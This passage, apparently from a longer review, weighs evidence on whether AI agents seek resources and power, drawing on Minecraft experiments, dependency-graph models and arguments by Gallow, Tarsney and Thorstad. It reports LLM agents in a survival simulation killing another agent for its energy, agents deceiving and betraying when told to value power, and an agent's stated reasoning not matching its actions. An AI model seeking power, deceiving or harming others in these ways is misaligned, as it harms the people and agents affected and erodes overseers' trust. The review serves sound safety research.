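Gallow finds that an ideal agent with random desires tends to leave less to chance, to preserve its present desires, and to choose options that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each one.

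The best reply is to count whole plans instead of comparing actions in pairs. Suppose a Minecraft agent can end the day with exactly one of ten results, nine of which are items made from wood and the tenth reaching a hilltop. Given any two results, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either. But if each of the ten is equally likely to be the one the agent wants most, nine agents in ten will start by going to the trees. Gallow's own third bias, towards more choices, leads to the same answer because wood opens up more choices. He accepts that this bias can overlap with gaining resources in particular decisions, and wood in Minecraft is a good example.

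The reply depends on which results are on the list, though. If the list included reaching each of fifty different hilltops, most agents would walk past the trees without gathering wood. Researchers who test Minecraft agents usually ask for items, so the goals they test come from the part of the list where wood matters. No experiment in Minecraft can settle whether most real-world goals are more like getting items or reaching hilltops.

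Thorstad objects to theorems that assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, because we want to know what is likely to happen given the choices designers will actually make. A result about goals that nobody has selected with any care shows, at most, that designers should use some judgement. Voyager illustrates how much their choices matter. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4 to look for rare resources, and it did so. Shelter would help a player with almost any goal survive the monsters, but one sentence in the instructions told GPT-4 never to propose building or digging one, even at night, because Wang and colleagues wanted the agent to keep exploring.

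Defenders can reply that controlling a more capable system will be much harder than editing Voyager's instructions. The philosopher Christian Tarsney sets out the reasoning in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. If agents tend by default to pursue some intermediate goal, it is hard to be very confident before deployment that training has removed the tendency, and even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be a serious worry. Thorstad answers that defenders have to argue for this difficulty rather than assume it, and Tarsney himself says it's unclear whether reliably removing such tendencies will turn out to be hard. Minecraft doesn't support either side, because it shows that instructions work on today's agents when little is at stake, which defenders never denied.

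Tarsney defends a version of convergence but doubts how much it can predict. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of those outcomes, that it can bring about. If one option lets an agent do everything another option allows, and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. He proves that unless we know something about the agent's goals, no ranking of options by power can predict such choices for every pair of options.

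Sometimes neither of two options gives more power in general, because the better one depends on what the player wants. Suppose a player in a made-up game can open one of two chests, each of which will yield a boat, a bed, a door or a bowl. The first lets the player rule out one item and then gives one of the other three at random. The second lets the player choose a favourite, which has a one-in-two chance of appearing, while each of the others has a one-in-six chance. A player who would be happy with anything but the bed should open the first chest, which is certain to satisfy them, while the second would fail one time in six. A player who wants only the boat should open the second, which gives them a one-in-two chance of getting it instead of one in three.

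Gathering wood is rarely like choosing between the chests, which helps defenders of the claim. A player with ten logs can do nearly everything that a player without them can, and a lot more, so wood comes close to the simple case in which one option includes the other. Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing power may fit that case too, though he warns that it takes quite a bit of idealisation to say that they help with any goal whatever. His doubt applies better to choices between resources, such as whether to spend an afternoon on wood or on coal.

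### The most favourable case

Tarsney's conclusion suggests a different argument against using Minecraft as evidence, which would apply even if the gathering is what it appears to be. He thinks convergence predicts most about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power. It predicts much less in a crowded world, where even the most powerful people can't get everything they want, and where pursuing power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life. A lone player in a survival world is much closer to the first situation, because given enough time they can dig up or rearrange nearly every block with nobody to object.

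Minecraft also has almost none of the obstacles that keep Gallow from trying to become a billionaire. A player can break a log by hand in seconds, the attempt almost never fails, and the recipes leave few ways to avoid gathering wood. We should therefore expect agents to pursue resources in Minecraft if they do so anywhere.

On this argument, a capable agent should gather resources for at least as large a share of its goals in Minecraft as in the real world, so the Minecraft share is an upper limit on the real-world share. If agents gathered wood for 95% of the goals that people gave them, the real-world figure for comparable resources could be anything up to 95%, so we would learn very little. If they gathered wood for only 20% of those goals, the real-world figure could be no more than 20%, which would be strong evidence against the pursuit claim.

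The asymmetry is real, but the ceiling is less certain than it looks. Money has more uses than wood. A traveller on the way to a hilltop has no use for logs but could spend money on a map, a guide or a ride, so resources might help with a larger share of goals in the real world than in the game. Rivals and longer horizons might also give real agents reasons to accumulate that a Minecraft agent doesn't have. The ceiling is most convincing for resources like wood, which one agent can gather at once, use for one job and then forget about.

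Restraint would count against the real-world claim only if the agent could have gathered the resource. The agents in *MineEvolve* often skipped prerequisites by mistake, which isn't the same as deciding to do without them. The source of the restraint also matters. If a developer successfully trained an agent to take no more than its task required, that would be encouraging evidence that designers can limit resource gathering. It would count against the pursuit claim, which concerns trained agents as they are, but not against Omohundro's claim, which makes an exception for drives that designers counteract.

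Another difficulty is that Minecraft tasks usually require gathering. An agent can't make a boat without planks, so it must collect wood or fail, and its success doesn't show whether it would collect wood given a choice. The informative cases are those where wood helps but isn't necessary. An agent can survive the night by building a hut or digging into a hillside, and it can cross a lake by boat or by swimming. Bostrom's definition, which is about better chances of success, fits these cases. If capable agents that nobody had rewarded or instructed to gather wood kept swimming when a boat would clearly have improved their chances, the pursuit claim would be hard to defend even for Minecraft.

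## Does it matter that designers drew the dependency graph?

Minecraft players need wood for almost everything because Mojang, the studio that makes the game, wrote the recipes that way, whereas nobody designed the dependencies in the real economy. A sceptic can therefore say that when agents with different goals all gather wood, their behaviour only reflects the studio's design. The strength of this objection depends on whether universal prerequisites have to be planned or also appear in economies that grow without a plan.

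### How far the graph runs through wood

Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCraft*, give a recent picture of the graph. They asked six language models to obtain as many different items as they could in two hours of game time, starting with nothing. Across all the runs the agents obtained 553 kinds of item, which is not the whole game. The researchers then graded each item by how hard its materials are to find:

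| What the item depends on | Number of items |
|---|---|
| Natural blocks on the surface drop it | 69 |
| Players make it from surface materials | 218 |
| It needs a creature or loot | 102 |
| It needs ores, deep rock, or materials from the game's other dimensions | 164 |

These grades follow two rules. A recipe takes the grade of its hardest ingredient, and an item that can be obtained in several ways takes the grade of the easiest. For example, a book needs paper and leather. Paper comes from sugar cane, which grows in the open, but leather comes from animals, so the book goes in the third row.

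Most of the graph consists of things made from other things. When it could act only on what it had seen, the strongest model obtained about 137 kinds of item per run, and it made about 95 of them by crafting or by using a tool on something.

The grades don't show how many items need wood, because Yi and colleagues leave mining tools out of the ingredients. They class stone as a surface material, for example, although a player can't collect it without a pickaxe. Counting the items that need wood means going through recipes one at a time, so a benchmark list of 67 items is a manageable sample. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used this list to test their agent, XENON, in *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*. The count below assumes a player who starts with nothing and then gathers, mines, hunts, crafts and smelts. The player takes nothing from villages, old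 mines or chests, doesn't trade, and gets no rare drops from monsters.

| Group | Items | Impossible without wood | Of those, items that contain wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Stone | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Iron | 16 | 16 | 9 |
| Gold | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Redstone | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Diamond | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Armour | 13 | 13 | 1 |
| Total | 67 | 66 | 42 |

The one exception is the stick, which a player can also get from a dead bush or two stalks of bamboo. Lee and colleagues also use a longer list of 120 items, of which 116 need wood. The other three exceptions are leather from cows, flint from gravel and arrows from skeletons.

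The last column of the table shows where the designers' choices matter most. Twenty-four items on the list, including a bucket, a compass and a diamond helmet, contain no wood. Players need wood for them only because stone and ore yield nothing to bare hands and most larger recipes require a crafting table. Either rule alone would still make many of these items depend on wood. For example, if players could mine stone by hand, they would still need a crafting table to make a furnace, and a furnace to smelt iron or gold.

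Neither rule has a close counterpart outside the game. Neolithic miners dug for flint with deer antler picks, and a person without timber can make a handle out of bone or metal.

The sample also overstates how often items require wood. Benchmark designers pick items at the end of long chains, because those test planning, and leave out easy ones like flowers. Long chains nearly always include a pickaxe, which is made with wood. If none of the 69 surface items that Yi and colleagues identified needed wood, the share of all 553 items that need it could be no higher than 88%. The result therefore depends on the designers who chose the goals as well as those who drew the graph.

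### A graph that nobody draws

A small model illustrates what happens without either. It leaves out nearly everything about real production except that people make things from other things.

Items arrive one at a time. The first two are raw materials, and each later item is made from two different earlier items picked at random. For a given early item, let *x* be the share of items so far that need it, directly or through other ingredients, counting the item itself.

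A new item avoids the early one only if both of its ingredients avoid it, and the probability of that is about (1 − *x*)². So the new item needs the early one with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)², which is 2*x* − *x*². For any share between zero and one, this is larger than *x*. Newcomers are therefore more likely to need the early item than existing items are, and they pull the share up. If *n* is the number of items so far, the share grows approximately as

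d*x*/d(ln *n*) = *x*(1 − *x*),

where ln *n* is the natural logarithm of *n*, which rises by the same amount every time the number of items doubles. Growth is slow while few items need the early one, fastest at a half, and slow again as the share nears one.

When the fifth item arrives, it is one of five, so its share starts at 20%. Solving the equation from that point gives a share of *n*/(*n* + 20) when there are *n* items. At 100 items, about 83% of them need the fifth. The same calculation gives 53% for the tenth item and 10% for the thirtieth.

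These figures are somewhat high because the equation follows the average course and ignores luck. One time in six, none of the next five items uses the fifth, and it then falls behind. The average over many random graphs is therefore closer to three-quarters than to 83%, which is still a large majority. Nobody singled out the fifth item, and it does better than the thirtieth only because it came earlier.

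The result depends on items having more than one ingredient. If every new item had a single ingredient, it would need the fifth item with probability *x*, the share of items that already needed it, and the average would stay at 20% however many items were added. With two ingredients, each new item needs everything that either ingredient needs.

### What substitutes do

Now suppose that every item has two alternative recipes, each with two random ingredients. A new item needs the early one only if both of its recipes do, which happens with probability (2*x* − *x*²)². The share grows only if this is larger than *x*, and that requires

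*x* > (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.38.

Below that point the share shrinks. The fifth item starts at 20%, where a new item has only a 13% chance of needing it, so its share falls towards zero. Only the first two items start with a share high enough to grow.

Real economies and Minecraft lie between these extremes, since some things have substitutes and others don't. If a fraction *s* of new items have a second recipe, and a small share *x* of existing items need the early item, then a new item needs it with probability of about 2*x*(1 − *s*). The share grows when *s* is less than a half, because this probability then exceeds *x*.

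So even without a designer, combining inputs creates universal prerequisites and substitutes remove them. A designer can choose which item becomes the prerequisite and keep substitutes out, as Mojang did with wood.

Whether something has substitutes also depends on how broadly we describe it. Minecraft players need wood, but they don't need oak, because birch or spruce will do. Nearly all the substitutes for one kind of wood are other kinds of wood. Yi and colleagues accept any of 20 variants when they score an agent for its first log, and any of 11 for planks. In the version of the game they use, players can also make planks from bamboo, but they first have to pack nine stalks into a block, which takes a crafting table.

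The model leaves out any reason for choosing one ingredient over another. Real producers look for substitutes when an input gets scarce or expensive. Japan's conquests in 1942 cut off most of the United States' natural rubber imports, and within a few years American factories were making synthetic rubber on a large scale. In the model, an item's recipes never change after the item arrives, so the model overstates how long an early input stays indispensable.

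A resource can be useful without being necessary. A town that can burn gas or coal needs neither one specifically, but it will still buy plenty of whichever is cheaper. Under Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence, a resource only has to improve an agent's chances of reaching its goal, and a resource with substitutes can still do that. But when there are substitutes, an observer can no longer predict exactly which resource the agent will go for.

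### Energy, money and computing power

Input-output tables record how much each industry buys from every other. In large economies, a few industries, such as electricity, wholesale trade, finance and road transport, sell to nearly all the others, while most sell to only a few. Nobody planned that pattern as a whole, although governments shaped parts of it. Similarly, one industry after another found a use for a handful of inventions, including the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which economists call general-purpose technologies. Both patterns are roughly what the first version of the model would lead us to expect, and they are the best reason to doubt that shared prerequisites are peculiar to games.

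Input-output tables show that some inputs are used almost everywhere, but they can't show that most goals would be out of reach without them. The tables record what industries bought at the prices of a given year, and a bakery that bought gas might have managed with electricity. The standard way to trace indirect needs, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed, assumes that each industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions and so rules out substitutes.

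Energy is the closest real counterpart to wood. Every physical process needs it because of physics, not because of anyone's recipe. Its sources are as replaceable as oak and birch, since a factory can run on electricity from coal, uranium or sunlight. Energy in general therefore supports the usefulness claim, but the claim that most goals call for oil would fail, as the claim about oak does.

Money works differently. It is an ingredient in hardly anything, but it gives people a second way to get nearly everything on sale, because someone who can pay for a chair doesn't need to cut down a tree. In the model, money replaces other prerequisites for the person who holds it and becomes a prerequisite itself. But it can't buy back a lost friendship, and people with credit, favours to call in or a generous employer can manage without much of it.

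An AI system needs computing power to take any action at all, but more of it doesn't always help. A translation program that can already finish an archive by the deadline gains little from twice as much, and better algorithms, more time or human translators could replace some of what it has. A Minecraft agent has no wood until it gathers its first log, whereas an office agent starts with the computing power someone has already given it.

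The real economy also divides the work. A lone Minecraft player who wants a bucket has to do every step, starting with gathering wood. Someone who buys a bucket from a shop depends on ore, coal and trucks but doesn't have to seek any of them, because other people have handled them. So even if every product depends on a resource, most agents won't necessarily seek it. They are more likely to seek resources that give them access to the others, which is a better argument that they will seek money and computing power than that they will seek steel.

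We can't carry over Minecraft's share of goals that need the main resource to the real world, because Mojang and the benchmark designers together fixed it at 66 in 67. The designed graph doesn't weaken Minecraft as evidence that agents will gather a resource most goals need, since that inference is about agents and doesn't depend on who drew the graph. It does require that agents respond to the graph they are in.

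### Altered recipes

Researchers can change the recipes to test whether an agent gathers wood because wood is useful or because it learned to from guides and recordings. If the recipes make a different material useful, the first kind of agent should gather that instead, while the second should keep gathering wood.

*Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt. It used Crafter, a survival game on a flat grid that is simpler than Minecraft but has similar tools and materials. Crafter has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or placing a table. *Mars* changed the game's terrain, so that trees might grow on sand; its survival rules, so that cows might attack; and the dependencies between tasks, so that mining one material might yield another, or a table might require diamonds. A program then checked that each new world was playable, with every achievement reachable, every tool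 useful, and enough material for every task.

Even with scrambled recipes, the agents were in a world whose designers had ensured that gathering resources would be useful, which isn't guaranteed in the real world.

Tang and colleagues tested language-model agents, which ran on a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, over nine trials in each world. An agent earned a point for each achievement, with small adjustments for gains and losses of health. They also trained reinforcement learners from scratch in each world for a million steps. These are the average rewards for three of the agents in the ordinary game and in a world where only the task dependencies had changed:

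| Agent | Ordinary game | Changed dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, trained separately in each world | 11.5 | 8.8 |
| ReAct, a language model that reasons before each action | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| Skill Library, a language-model agent that stores successful plans | 8.0 | 1.5 |

Each copy of Dreamer knew only the world it had trained in, so it had no old habits to unlearn. It still earned about a quarter less reward in the changed world, probably because that world was simply harder. ReAct lost about a third, not much more than Dreamer. The Skill Library agent, which Tang and colleagues adapted from Voyager and a similar system, lost about four-fifths. It did about as well as before when only the terrain or only the survival rules changed, so the changed recipes caused the drop. The researchers suggest that it did badly because it planned many steps ahead and remembered only the plans that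 had worked.

In the changed world, agents could pick up diamonds by hand and needed two of them to place a table. The Skill Library agent collected diamonds more often than in the ordinary game but placed tables less often. It had the new key material but mostly failed to use it to make tables.

The agents did much better when given the rules. In a world with changed survival rules and changed dependencies, ReAct's overall score, which averages its success rates across the achievements, rose from 1.3% to 9.2% when its instructions included the new rules. By comparison, it scored 11.6% in the ordinary game with the rules supplied. So GPT-4 could mostly act on an unfamiliar graph when given one, but it was poor at discovering one. Tang and colleagues also built an agent that wrote down general rules as it played, and after five episodes it had found only about 28% of the true ones.

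Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the test with real Minecraft items. They used a text-only simulation in which an action succeeds immediately if the agent has the right materials, so clumsy movement couldn't affect the result. They altered some recipes by replacing one required item with a random one. Their agents started with a dependency graph predicted by a small language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and with what the agents had learned from carrying out three human-written plans. This starting knowledge was enough to obtain 16 of the 67 goal items under the ordinary rules and 9 under the heaviest alterations.

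The researchers then let each agent play for 3,000 steps, repeated this 15 times, and measured the share of the 67 items for which the agent's recorded requirements matched the game's exactly. The three versions below differ only in how the agent corrects a recipe that keeps failing:

| Who corrects the recipe | Ordinary recipes | Heavily altered recipes |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed program | 97% | 97% |
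| The language model itself | 57% | 30% |
| Nobody | 53% | 13% |

XENON's program, in the first row, counts successes and failures for each item and each of the three possible actions (mining, crafting and smelting). Once all three have failed repeatedly, it treats the item's ingredients as wrong and deletes them. Of the items the agent has already obtained, it then takes the three with the most similar names and copies their ingredients, increasing the quantities after each further failure.

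When the language model had to correct itself, it often repeated its mistakes. For example, it predicted that an iron nugget takes iron ore and a crafting table, when it actually takes an iron ingot. Shown the failed attempt and working recipes for similar items, it gave the same answer. The model was weak to begin with, since only 23% of its first predictions listed the right ingredients, even ignoring quantities. A larger model might make better first predictions and better corrections. But GPT-4 had the same trouble with discovery in *Mars*, and neither experiment included a model from 2026.

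In another test, the recipes changed halfway through the run. The agents knew which seven items had new requirements but not what those requirements were. XENON worked out all seven. The agent that relied on the language model's self-correction got 80% of them, and one that never revised its predictions got 49%, presumably because agents sometimes make an item by luck and then record what went into it. When the required action also changed, from crafting to mining or smelting, every agent except XENON scored zero.

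The language models in these experiments relied heavily on their prior information about the game, and the agents that reliably followed the new graph did so because a person had written a program to make them. This fits the suspicion that an ordinary Minecraft agent may gather wood partly because its training text describes players doing so, but it doesn't show that memory is the whole explanation. A person who follows a recipe is still cooking in order to eat, and we can test this by seeing whether they change the recipe when it fails. By that test, XENON's gathering is fairly fully instrumental, although its designers built in the disposition to change course.

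XENON also stockpiles when an item still fails after several revisions, trying to collect eight of every resource it has ever used in a recipe before it attempts the item again. A rival agent, adapted from an earlier system called ADAM, did this for every item from the start. With dependable controls, ADAM learned about 60% of the recipes, so stockpiling without knowing what is needed can work. With a less capable controller, it learned nothing new, because it needed eight gold ingots before trying a new item and the controller never gathered more than seven in an episode. Stockpiling helped here because the agents didn't know what their goals required, a reason for gathering a surplus that wouldn't arise if they knew every recipe. But the researchers chose the number eight and the rule for using it, so the agents didn't develop this tendency themselves.

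Neither experiment directly tested whether agents stop collecting a material once it stops being useful. *Mars* scores achievements and XENON's accuracy measure scores recipes, so an agent could keep cutting trees for no reason without directly losing points. A direct test would change the recipes so that tool handles and crafting tables need clay, which players can dig by hand, instead of wood. It would leave the trees in place and count both the logs and the clay that agents collect.

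## Does an abundant world without rivals inflate or hide accumulation?

An experiment that counts the logs agents collect also needs a standard for how many are too many, and that depends on how easily an agent could get more later. Twenty spare logs might be sensible for a player beside the only trees in a desert but pointless for one in a forest. In Minecraft, getting more is usually very easy.

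This abundance inflates gathering because wood takes so little effort to collect that agents will collect it even for goals that would not justify much effort. But it also makes wood easy to replace, which removes most of the reason to stockpile, so an agent that would hoard in a poorer world might show no sign of it in Minecraft.

### How much there is to gather

In the Java edition, the original desktop version of the game, a border stops players just short of 30 million blocks from the centre in each direction, according to the Minecraft Wiki's *World boundary*. The world is about 60,000 kilometres across, with roughly seven times the surface area of the Earth. Walking from the centre to the edge takes around 140 days according to the wiki, though it would take only about 80 without stopping at the normal speed of 4.3 metres a second.

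In a half-hour trial, an agent can walk less than eight kilometres and sees almost none of the Minecraft world, so its supplies depend mainly on where it starts. In the item-collecting test in *Project Sid*, some agents started on the surface among plenty of resources, while others started in caves and had to find a way out. Some collected fewer than five kinds of item in half an hour, and *Project Sid* attributes the wide spread in results mostly to the starting places. Researchers who start an agent in a forest make wood abundant for it, whatever the size of the world.

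Carrying limits hardly matter for wood. A full inventory of logs makes more than 9,000 planks. A chest takes eight planks, or two logs, to make and stores another 1,728 logs. An agent that stops at ten logs has therefore not run out of room.

Tools wear out, which is a reason to keep some spare material. In the Java edition, an iron pickaxe lasts for 250 blocks and a diamond one for 1,561, according to the Minecraft Wiki. But replacements take little material, since one log makes enough sticks for four stone pickaxes. Digging through a thousand blocks of stone wears out seven stone pickaxes and most of an eighth, which together take two logs. The digging supplies far more cobblestone than the new pickaxes need.

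Tool wear can therefore explain a handful of extra logs on a trip for diamonds, but not a hundred. It also gives a player a reason to keep wood instead of finished tools, because tools don't stack. Eight spare pickaxes fill eight of the 36 inventory slots, while the logs for their handles fit in one.

### When a surplus is worth taking

Suppose an agent beside some trees already has all the wood its current goal requires. Let *c* be the cost of taking another load now, *p* the chance that the wood will be gone later, and *L* the loss if it is gone, with *c* and *L* measured in seconds of the agent's time. The surplus is worth taking when

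*pL* > *c*.

The loss *L* must account for the chance that the agent never wants more wood. If the agent will stop for good once it has built a boat, *L* is zero, so it should leave the surplus even if a rival is about to cut down the last tree.

If a load takes 20 seconds to collect, the rule gives these results:

| Chance the wood is gone (*p*) | Loss if it is (*L*) | Expected loss (*pL*) | Take the surplus? |
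|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 60 seconds | 1.2 seconds | No |
| 0.5 | 60 seconds | 30 seconds | Yes |
| 0.02 | 600 seconds | 12 seconds | No |
| 0.5 | 600 seconds | 300 seconds | Yes |

The top row applies to a lone agent in a forest, which can walk to the next tree if one disappears. The bottom row applies to an agent that shares a desert grove with a rival, where gathering the surplus takes 20 seconds and saves an average of 300. Both agents could have the same goal and equally good judgement.

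Abundance usually lowers *c*, *L* and *p* together, so its effect depends on which falls most. A surplus becomes more attractive when gathering is quick, but less attractive when lost wood is quick to replace. If *L* is 60 seconds and *c* is 20 seconds, the agent should take the surplus only if *p*, the chance of losing the wood, is above one in three. Halving both *L* and *c* leaves that threshold unchanged. In a game with no rivals and many trees, *p* falls almost to zero, so abundance mostly discourages stockpiling.

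The rule leaves out an ordinary reason to take extra wood, which is to avoid another trip later. Suppose the trees are a minute's walk from the agent's base and the agent has an even chance of needing one more log. Collecting that log now takes about three seconds and saves an average of a minute of walking, even if the trees will always be there. Shoppers buy a month's rice at once for the same reason, even when they expect no shortage. Researchers shouldn't count a few spare logs in a Minecraft agent's inventory as evidence of hoarding.

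An agent can also lose its stockpile before using it, if it dies or a thief empties its chest. If *q* is the chance of this, the surplus is worth taking when *p*(1 − *q*)*L* > *c*. With *p* at 0.5 and *L* at 60 seconds, raising *q* from 0 to 0.5 cuts the expected benefit from 30 seconds to 15, which is no longer worth the effort. If someone owns the resource, *c* should also include any penalty the owner can impose.

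Rivals change the problem because the risk to one agent depends on what the other does. Suppose two agents share a grove, and each would lose 600 seconds if the wood ran out. If each takes only what it needs, the chance that the wood will be gone later is 0.02, the expected loss is 12 seconds, and neither has a reason to take more. If one starts stripping the grove, the other's chance of finding no wood later rises to 0.5 and its expected loss to 300 seconds, so it should start stripping the grove too. Either restraint or a rush for wood can therefore persist with the same agents in the same grove.

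Omohundro's argument that an agent can keep resources from others by acquiring them early applies only if the agent has rivals. A Minecraft agent that plays alone has no need to gather resources before someone else does, so its restraint is very weak evidence of how it would behave if it had to compete.

### Free diamonds

Creative mode is the extreme case, because *p* is zero there and a stockpile has no use. Wood in survival mode is already a free lunch in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's sense, but it takes time to collect. In creative mode, a player who wants a wooden house picks planks from a menu instead of collecting wood.

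The agent in Andrzejewski's experiment, which typed commands instead of mining, had something close to this abundance. He told it to produce as many diamonds as possible inside an area 100 blocks wide, 100 long and 320 high. One command could fill up to 32,768 blocks with any material, so about a hundred commands could turn the whole area into diamond blocks. In survival mode, a diamond block takes nine diamonds, so filling the area would take nearly 29 million diamonds.

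Gathering disappeared here even though the agent had the kind of unlimited goal that Bostrom and Omohundro worry about. This fits the view that agents gather because they need materials, since an agent that could create diamonds didn't need to mine them. But Andrzejewski's agent never faced a choice between mining and creating. Its instructions called it an all-powerful god and, after early trouble, emphasised the fill command. A better test would be to give one agent the tools for both and see whether it still collected wood when it could create planks directly.

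Early on, the agent also tried commands that created chests of diamonds and placed diamonds on creatures. These affected places outside its area and crashed the game. This damage doesn't support the conflict claim, because the agent needed nothing outside its area and the commands reached further than it or its designer had intended.

With the revised instructions, the agent began well, placing only diamond blocks for its first five to ten actions, but then drifted. At about the fourteenth action it switched to diamond ore, the rock that diamonds come from, and at the twenty-second it filled an area with gold ore. Over the next twenty or so actions it moved on to building a castle of gold, glass and other materials that it treated as valuable. The drift began at roughly the same point in several trials.

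Gold did nothing to produce diamonds in that world, though someone who watched only the later actions might take the agent's gold gathering for convergent resource acquisition. Andrzejewski suspects that the agent chose a slightly wrong material by chance and then copied its own recent actions. It could see its last ten actions as well as its instructions, so each odd choice would have made the next one more likely. He didn't test this explanation directly.

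Andrzejewski added a second language model with no memory of earlier steps, which periodically checked what the agent was doing and restated the goal when it strayed. None of the five initial attempts filled the area properly, and all five attempts with the checker did. If the changes had made no difference, the chance of all five successes falling in the later group would have been 1 in 252. He had also revised the instructions during the project, so the checker may not be the only reason for the improvement.

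The drift matters more for accumulation than the repair, because an agent can build up a large stock only if it keeps the same goal, or the habit of collecting, for long enough. This agent drifted from a one-sentence goal within about fourteen actions. Weak persistence could hide accumulation in long Minecraft runs even where resources are scarce enough to justify it.

### Two agents and no food

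We need experiments with scarce resources to see what abundance might be hiding. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes one based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. The experiment took place on a 30-by-30 grid. Agents used two units of energy to move and one to stay still, and died when they ran out. Stepping on an energy source gave an agent 50 units. Agents could also send messages, share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

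The instructions described these rules but set no goal, so the study can't test the pursuit claim directly. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models picked up survival habits from human writing, which is different from working out that energy is useful.

The agents didn't all behave alike when energy was plentiful. In runs with GPT-4o-mini, most agents reproduced soon after reaching 150 units of energy, while a substantial minority built up larger reserves first. In another set of runs, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled in the rich areas once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit. GPT-4o agents kept exploring the grid even though they had enough energy. They may not have been looking for more, and a large reserve could be savings for another offspring.

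An agent's written reasoning could also be a poor guide to its behavior. In one sample response, an agent with 343 units of energy and several sources nearby wrote that it was "prioritizing systematic energy accumulation" but chose to stay where it was. An experimenter would record it as an accumulator based on its written reasoning, but not based on its movements.

Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side with 20 units each in a grid with no energy sources. Each agent could stand still for about 20 steps before dying, and killing the other could at best double that time. They ran eight models with the ordinary instructions and again with one extra sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game." These are the shares of trials in which agents attacked or shared:

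| Model | Attacked, ordinary prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, ordinary prompt | Shared, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
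| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Scarcity led three of the eight models to attack. In many trials the two agents searched for energy together until both died. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, so the table gives little support to Masumori and Ikegami's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive. The company that trained a model seems to matter at least as much as its size.

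The attacks are closer to the conflict claim than anything in an empty Minecraft forest, since the attacker took energy that another agent needed to live. But they don't show agents taking more than they need, because both agents were about to run out of energy. The instructions also listed killing as a way to get energy, and the agents had few other options in a world with no food.

The extra sentence matters for Minecraft because nearly everything a language model has read about Minecraft treats it as a game. If that has the same effect on agents as the extra sentence had on GPT-4o, Minecraft experiments would understate how aggressively agents behave when they take a situation to be real. Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's change in behavior as a sign that its attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. An equally plausible explanation is that the ordinary instructions resembled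 a survival story, in which desperate characters attack each other, and the extra sentence led the model to imitate a different kind of text.

There is also little data behind the change. Every rate in the table is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials in each condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the ordinary instructions and in one of six with the extra sentence. If the sentence had no effect, a drop that large would still occur about 4% of the time for any one model, and the researchers compared eight. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often either way. Calling the world a game may reduce attacks by some models, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. In Minecraft the effect might even be reversed, because killing other players for their belongings is a familiar part of the game.

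### A shortage with reasons to cooperate

Agents may also respond to scarcity by cooperating, particularly if they expect to meet again. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents. Each day the agents chose which of three factories to work at, and the workers at each factory divided its output equally. An agent used about one unit of resources a day and was removed when it could no longer meet this need. Agents could also look for better work, raise new members, give resources away or attack.

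The factories couldn't feed everybody, because together they could produce at most 25 units a day, about what the 25 agents consumed, and each approached its maximum only when it had many workers. If the factories had been the same size and the agents had spread out evenly, each factory would have run at about two-thirds of its capacity, for a total of about 17 units a day. The agents began with seven to nine units each, enough to cover that shortfall for about 24 days.

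A reserve was useful in this world, and agents could get one by taking someone else's. Yet without special instructions, GPT-4o agents cooperated far more often than they betrayed each other, whereas Masumori and Ikegami found an 83% attack rate for the same model. The two experiments measured conflict differently, so we can't compare the rates directly. Still, the agents in the community had savings, income and neighbours who would remember them for at least a few days, while the two agents in the empty grid had almost nothing to gain from being trusted.

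Zhang and colleagues kept the shortage fixed and varied the agents' values, adding instructions that emphasised or removed one of ten basic human values from a standard list in psychology. When they removed benevolence from all the agents, the population quickly collapsed. When they emphasised power, the population stayed lower than normal. Emphasis on power also correlated with more betrayal and more deception (0.87 for each, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

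Telling an agent to value power makes power a final goal, so these results give little evidence about agents that seek resources as a means. They do show that the same shortage can produce quite different amounts of conflict depending on what the agents care about. Removing benevolence has roughly the same effect as lowering Δ in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, where Δ is the most an agent could lose from what happens to a region. This is because an agent that cares less about its neighbours loses less by robbing them.

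But emphasising power also went with somewhat more cooperation, and removing it left the community easier to push into collapse. Zhang and colleagues used another language model to label the agents' behaviour, and they warn that it may share the agents' biases. They also describe the community as a stress test that doesn't predict what would happen where resources are plentiful. Likewise, results from a Minecraft forest don't predict what agents would do in a community like this one.

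### What plenty looked like in Project Sid

Putting many agents in one Minecraft world does not necessarily create rivals. The largest early experiments of this kind, in *Project Sid* (2024), did not make agents compete for much. In one test, 49 agents told to explore and gather collected about 320 kinds of item in four hours, roughly a third of all those in the game. This shows how much a group can find when told to look, but nobody measured whether the agents kept more of any one item than they could use.

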